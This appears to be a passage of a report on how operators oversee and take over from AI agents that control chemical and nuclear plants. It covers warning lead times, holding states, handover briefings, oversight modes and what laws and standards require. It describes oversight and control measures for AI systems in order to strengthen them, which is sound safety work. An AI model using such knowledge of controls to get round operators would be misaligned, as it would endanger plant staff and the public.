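How much warning an alarm at a fixed valve position gives depends on how fast the valve is opening. If the reactor's cooling valve is opening by one percentage point every four minutes, an alarm at 95% leaves 20 minutes before the valve is fully open. If it's opening by a point a minute, the same alarm leaves only five. An agent could instead give its warning when 30 minutes remain, which is at 92.5% in the slow case and 70% in the fast one.

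In Chemical Processing's *What Is the Best Way to Manage Transient Operations* (2024), the safety specialist Trish Kerin also recommends treating an unusually fast rise as an early sign of trouble. But such forecasts can change quickly. If the valve in the slow case starts moving twice as fast just after the warning, the 30 minutes become 15. So the warning should give a range, such as 15 to 30 minutes, and the operator should treat the lower figure as the limit.

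A stable holding state can give operators more time than a warning can. The Halden startup agent paused when it met a problem, kept the plant as it was and waited for the operator to press "Continue". Operators were unsure what to do during the pause. A hold should therefore come with instructions, including how long it can last and what to check before continuing. It also has to keep the process stable, not just freeze the valves, as the batch reactor accident in England showed.

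The Halden operators also wanted more control over the agent. Jamieson suggested letting them adjust how fast it works and how it responds to errors. Slowing down a grade change could give an operator time to catch up without stopping it completely, if the reactor can safely stay at the temperatures in between.

If there is enough time, the operator can take over one loop at a time. On the polystyrene reactor, they might start with the feed, check that the plant responds as expected, and then take the temperature setpoint. The temperature loop could keep adjusting the cooling valve throughout. Vogl's aviators also dealt with one task at a time, but a reactor's loops affect one another. The novice on the Nanjing simulator upset the argon content with a single valve. Engineers should therefore work out which loops need to be handed over together.

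Adding a person during a transition doesn't necessarily improve a crew's performance. In simulator research on nuclear crews, a technical adviser helped in some situations but didn't improve performance overall. The adviser may have been too busy with tasks from the supervisor to give independent advice, and had a better overview when watching the crew on video from another room.

Advice alone may not be enough. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes further observations from the simulated formaldehyde plant, where 92 volunteers, mainly students, had to take over after equipment failed. In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told them to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the rest, but none of them fully followed the instruction. A second operator handling the other alarms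 might have helped more than the instruction did.

An extra person can also check things that no screen shows. Kerin once walked through a gas plant shortly before a startup and noticed a pipe joint without a gasket, and a full check then found nine or ten such joints. She also advises writing decisions down and making sure everyone knows who is in charge. This advice comes from experience and is not a tested method.

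### What an agent could learn from shift handovers

A shift handover, in which one operator passes a running plant to another, is the nearest thing in industry to a briefing from an agent. Patterson and colleagues (2004), in *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, observed handovers at NASA's mission control, two Canadian nuclear plants, a railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre. They identified 21 strategies, such as meeting face to face so that the newcomer could ask questions, making it clear when responsibility passed, and delaying the handover if something critical was happening. These observations show what experienced people do, but not how many accidents their strategies prevent.

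Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, advises taking particular care with a handover when the plant is outside normal operation, when someone has overridden a safety system, or when the person taking over has been away for a long time. An operator who takes over from an agent during a startup may face both of the first two conditions. The third also applies if they haven't run the reactor by hand for a year, even if they never left the control room.

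The best evidence that a fixed format works comes from hospitals. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, Starmer and colleagues (2014) studied 10,740 admissions to children's wards at nine hospitals. Doctors learned to give the severity of the illness, a summary, a list of tasks and a plan for what might go wrong. The receiving doctor then repeated the main points. Errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. But the hospitals also introduced training and observation, and the study had no comparison group, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the format.

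A briefing for a grade change that stopped on the way from 130 °C to 145 °C could follow the same pattern:

> **14:20. The grade change has stopped at 138 °C** because the product analyser has shown the same value since 13:55, and the cause is unknown. The agent is holding temperature and feed and will make no other changes. You take over both setpoints when you press Accept. The plant can stay like this until about 18:20, when the off-specification tank will be full. The feed has been cut by 10%, the product has been diverted to that tank, and the high-temperature alarm has been raised from 140 °C to 152 °C. The last 7 °C of heating has not been done, and the feed has not been restored. The next step is to wait for the laboratory result, due at 15:00, and then either finish the change or return to 130 °C. If you return, the alarm needs to be lowered to 140 °C. Before accepting, you need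 to enter what you plan to do and check the temperature on the second gauge.

The last line replaces the doctor's repetition of the main points. If the operator enters "finish heating now", the software can display a warning that the laboratory result hasn't arrived. The operator also needs to be able to ask questions, such as how fast the cooling valve moved during heating. The list of completed steps should come from the control system's records rather than from a language model's memory, because a well-written briefing can still be wrong.

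The instruction to wait matters too. Some of the formaldehyde plant's procedures didn't include a waiting time after an action, and volunteers were tempted to react immediately. Other volunteers dropped the AI's advice when it seemed to conflict with the written procedure. An agent's briefing should therefore use the same step names and limits as the plant's procedures.

A shift handover normally happens at a known time, but an agent may fail without warning. The software should therefore update the briefing every few minutes and store it on a separate computer. If the agent crashes, the operator will at least have a recent account of what it was doing. Nobody has yet tested such a briefing with process operators.

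### Changing the form of oversight with the state of the plant

Engineers could also have the agent work under supervision in steady running and require approval at hold points during transitions. The operator would then answer fewer requests in normal running but follow the plant more closely when it changed state. The table compares this with the alternatives.

| Steady running | Transitions | Main advantage | Main weakness |
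|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Supervision | The rules never change | The operator may have to take over without having followed the steps |
| Approval | Approval | The operator sees every proposal | Proposals queue, and people may approve them out of habit |
| Supervision | Approval at hold points | The operator is most involved when the plant is least familiar | The operator may not know which rules apply |
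| Approval | Supervision | A well-tested sequence doesn't have to wait | The operator is least involved when the plant is least familiar |

The third arrangement looks best for a startup with safe stopping points. The fourth might suit a frequent grade change that the program has completed hundreds of times and where waiting would waste product. *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*, by Qing, Liu and colleagues, offers some support for keeping operators involved. In experiments with nuclear emergency procedures, a high degree of automation gave good performance and a lower workload but reduced situation awareness. Emergencies aren't ordinary transitions, though, and the experiments didn't include a change of rules partway through.

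That change is itself a handover, because responsibility for the next action passes between the operator and the agent. It can go wrong even if no valve moves. Suppose the agent switches to approval when a grade change begins and asks permission to send the plastic to the off-specification tank. The operator, used to supervising, assumes the agent has already done it. If the operator doesn't see the request for 30 minutes, at five tonnes an hour, 2.5 tonnes of the wrong plastic go into the tank for good product.

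The opposite mistake can happen at the end of a grade change. The software might mark the change complete because the reactor has been at 145 °C for an hour, although most of the old plastic is still in the vessel. The agent can now act without approval, so it sends the product to the normal tank. The operator still expects a request first and, seeing none, assumes that nothing has changed. Something similar happened on Asiana 214, where the pilots didn't notice that the automation had stopped controlling the speed.

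Hall et al. describe three types of computer-based procedure. The first only displays the instructions, the second also shows live plant data, and the third can carry out steps itself. If a plant switches between the second and third types, the operator might see the same list of steps even though responsibility for carrying them out has changed.

The agent should gain freedom only after the operator confirms the change. It can lose freedom automatically, but it should then put the plant in a holding state and tell the operator that it is waiting. When the agent's level of freedom changes, any unanswered proposals should lapse and appear again under the new rules. The screen should also list what the agent may do without asking, since a label such as "supervised" requires the operator to remember what it permits.

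These precautions come from accidents and research on modes, but no one has tested the whole scheme with professional process operators. Grade changes would be a good place to start because they are frequent. A plant that makes one a week would switch the form of oversight twice per change, or 104 times a year. At each switch, someone could ask the operator, "Who is responsible for the next step?" and compare the answer with the control system's setting.

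## What do laws and standards require of the person in charge?

None of the main laws and standards for process plants requires an operator to approve every action an automated controller takes. Most require trained people, a way to stop the automation, or both, and let the company decide the rest. The table compares six of them as they stood in late 2026. IEC 61511 and ISO/IEC TS 8200 are standards rather than laws, although safety regulators use IEC 61511 as a benchmark.

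| Law or standard | Does it demand approval or supervision? | Does it address handover? | Does it require proof that a person can take over in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US process safety rule (29 CFR 1910.119) | Neither | Not between automation and people | No, only a record that operators understood their training |
| IEC 61511, on safety instrumented systems | Neither | Only as a response to an alarm | Yes, if the company counts that response as protection |
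| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Supervision of high-risk systems | It requires a safe stop | No timed test |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Supervision of self-driving machines | The machine must alert its supervisor | No timed test |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200, on controlling AI | Neither | Yes | It covers testing in general terms |
| US nuclear rules | Supervision by operators | Through staffing and control-room design | Usually, through simulator tests |

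### Procedures and training in the United States

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA) process safety rule, *1910.119*, covers plants with large amounts of dangerous chemicals. For flammable liquids, the threshold is about 4.5 tonnes in one place. Styrene is flammable enough to count, and a reactor that makes five tonnes of plastic an hour and holds its contents for three hours contains at least 15 tonnes. The rule would therefore apply to the polystyrene plant if it were in the United States.

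The company must have written procedures for seven phases:

- initial startup;
- normal operations;
- temporary operations;
- emergency shutdown, including when it is necessary and which qualified operators are responsible for it;
- emergency operations;
- normal shutdown;
- startup after major maintenance or an emergency shutdown.

The Environmental Protection Agency has a parallel rule, eCFR's *§ 68.69 Operating procedures*, with the same phases. Grade changes are not on the list, so a company could treat them as normal operations and write little about them. The phases are also defined by what the plant is doing and don't specify who is controlling it, so a startup procedure could cover every step an agent takes without explaining how an operator should take over partway through.

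Nonbinding OSHA guidance partly fills this gap. It advises companies with computer-controlled processes to describe the software's logic and how the control system relates to the equipment. Engineers can describe the logic of a startup sequence with fixed steps, but an agent that learned from data may have no logic that anyone can write down.

Operators must learn the process and its procedures before they work on it, with emphasis on hazards and emergencies. They need refresher training at least every three years, and the employer must record how it checked that each operator understood the training. A written test could serve as that check, so an operator who takes over from an agent once every eight years could complete two refresher courses in between without ever practising a takeover.

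Installing an agent would normally count as a change in technology. The company would have to assess its effects on safety and train the affected operators before startup. The same duty existed in 2008, when Bayer's managers at Institute decided that operators needed no formal training on the unit's new control system.

### When an operator's response counts as protection

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, requires enough separation between protection and ordinary control that one fault can't disable both. If the polystyrene agent and the trip at 160 °C relied on the same temperature sensor, a sensor stuck at 130 °C would give the agent a false reading and prevent the trip. For the same reason, the agent shouldn't be able to change trip limits or bypass interlocks.

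Engineers estimate how often an accident would happen by multiplying how often something goes wrong by the probability that each layer of protection fails. *Control systems*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives figures for this. An operator's action typically fails one time in ten, and one time in a hundred at best. A company also can't claim that an ordinary control system fails less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The same limit would apply to an agent in that system, however good its record.

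Suppose the polystyrene reactor loses its cooling once every five years. An alarm sounds at 140 °C, and the operator has to cut the feed. If the operator fails one time in ten and the trip one time in a hundred, the yearly frequency of a runaway reaction is

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0002

or once in 5,000 years. If the operator fails half the time, it becomes once in 1,000 years. The alarm and the trip are unchanged, so the company's calculation may still show 5,000.

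Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a company that counts an operator's response towards reducing risk must have a sensor, an alarm, an operator's action and the equipment that carries it out. If the company claims that the response reduces the risk by a factor of up to ten, the alarm needs more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than an ordinary one. If it claims a larger reduction, the whole chain, including the operator, becomes part of a safety instrumented system.

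General watchfulness doesn't count as protection under this definition. An operator might notice the cooling valve slowly opening and prevent an accident, but there is no alarm or defined response for the company to test. An approval gate doesn't meet the definition either, so the company can't count it as this kind of protection, though it may still make the plant safer.

*Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*, a paper for chemical engineers, requires a valid layer to be specific, auditable, independent and dependable. An agent could undermine independence and dependability. If it caused the overheating through a wrong diagnosis and then offered the same diagnosis when the alarm sounded, the operator's response would no longer be independent of the original mistake. The response may also not be dependable if months of uneventful supervision have left the operator inattentive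 or out of practice. More than a third of Manzey's approval group accepted a wrong diagnosis. They were students judging advice, not operators answering an alarm, so the figure can't replace HSE's, but it is a reason to test the one-in-ten assumption after an agent has been running for some time.

The operator must also have enough time to respond. In the earlier pressure example, the operator needed eight minutes but had only seven, so the company should not count that response as a safeguard.

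Process Improvement Institute (2026), a consultancy, argues that many companies are too reluctant to rely on people. Instruments fail too, and a person can recognise a false alarm and prevent an unnecessary shutdown. But people can also explain away a real alarm, as the operator at the Institute plant did.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), those people should be able to understand what the system can and can't do. The European Commission's *Article 14* adds that they must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse it, stop the system safely, and remain aware of automation bias.

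This amounts to supervision with an override. The article requires approval only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A plant could use an approval step to meet the article's requirements, but it doesn't have to.

Being aware of automation bias may not help much, since many of Manzey's students accepted the wrong diagnosis despite a warning. Having the authority to override the system may matter more. A separate article requires companies to give the people who oversee a high-risk system the necessary competence, training and authority. The Yokkaichi operators who phoned before stopping the AI seem to have been unsure whether they had that authority.

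Article 14's stop provision requires a button or similar means of bringing "the system" to a halt in a safe state. "The system" here means the AI, and stopping it safely may not leave the plant safe. If an agent halts in the middle of a grade change, the reactor keeps running between grades. The article doesn't specify what information the agent must give the operator when it stops, or how quickly the operator must take over.

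Suppliers must show in their technical documentation that a system complies. They could describe the stop button, the displays and the training without measuring how many bad setpoints operators catch. The EU postponed the requirements partly because the official standards that should make them more precise are late.

### Which plant controllers are high-risk

Article 14 may never apply to many chemical-plant controllers. An AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a pressure vessel or a machine, and EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product. The relevant laws cover particular kinds of equipment, not a chemical plant as a whole.

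An AI system can also be high-risk because of how people use it. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* describes one such category, which covers safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A power company's AI could fall into this category, but the list does not include chemical plants.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, clarifies what a safety component is. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, automation or quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

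The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May 2026, two months before this change became law. One example in the guidelines is an AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Although this purpose is not safety, the AI is still a safety component if the appliance's design means that a failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. A safety component is high-risk only if it also meets the other conditions. The table applies the rules to industrial systems.

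| AI system | Safety component? | When the high-risk rules would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts runaway pressure in a vessel and triggers a shutdown | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Monitors gas concentrations in an explosive atmosphere and orders a shutdown | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Stops a robot when a person enters its cell | Yes | By 2 August 2028, through the Machinery Regulation |
| Protects the public electricity supply from dangerous faults | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
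| Adjusts the polystyrene reactor to increase output | Only if its failure would endanger people | 2 August 2028 |
| Schedules grade changes to reduce waste | Probably not | Not applicable |

The polystyrene agent is a borderline case. It could overheat the reactor by raising the temperature and the feed together, but its owner could argue that the trip at 160 °C would stop the reaction, so a mistake would only disrupt production. The gas-appliance example depends on the product's design, which suggests that independent protection would help the owner's case. If so, good protective equipment could exempt the plant from the oversight rules, leaving the operator's attention with less legal protection.

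Systems already on the market or in use when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. So a plant could install an agent in 2027 and use it for years without having to meet Article 14. It may be hard to tell when retraining an agent counts as a significant change.

Every company that uses AI must already take measures to help its staff understand it, whether or not the system is high-risk. These measures must take into account the staff's training and the setting in which they use AI. The 2026 amendment weakened this duty and clarified that companies don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

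### Machinery, handovers and nuclear plants

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces its older rules on machinery from January 2027. It describes in some detail human-on-the-loop control for machines that move around by themselves, such as driverless trucks in a warehouse. The supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and be able to stop it remotely. The machine must warn the supervisor of present or approaching danger that requires intervention, and it must not run if the supervisory function is off.

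These rules would cover a driverless truck moving sacks of polystyrene but not the agent controlling the reactor. A similar rule for agents would be useful, because operators at the Nanjing air separation plant got no warning until an alarm went off. For high-risk AI in machinery, the EU has moved the detailed duties from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to that regulation, including human oversight, that apply by August 2028. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, manufacturers won't need a separate assessment under each law.

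The ISO/IEC technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) addresses handover most directly. It covers whether people can observe an AI system's state, how control passes from one party to another, what resources that takes, and how to deal with uncertainty during the transfer. These topics match the problems of a half-finished grade change well. But the specification is a basic framework for all kinds of AI systems, so a plant would still have to work out its own time limits and test its own crews.

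Nuclear regulators have more experience of testing crews. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews a new control room, it normally expects the applicant to test the complete design with operators on a simulator. This comes closest to proving that people can take over in time, although the result depends on whether the scenarios include a failure of the automation itself. The scenarios in Halden's procedure experiment did not include one.

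The NRC's newest licensing rule, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026). Under the older approach, the NRC set the number of licensed operators for each unit. Staff guidance in NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* now lets applicants propose the number of operators and their qualifications. The proposal must cover all modes of operation, so a company can't justify a small crew based only on steady operation.

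Part 53 also allows remote operation and a simpler operator licence, which PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* links to "self-reliant-mitigation facilities", reactors designed to stay safe in an accident without human action. A polystyrene plant could follow the same principle. If its trip and cooling could make the reactor safe unaided, the company wouldn't have to prove that an operator would respond within minutes. It would still need people who know how to restart the plant.
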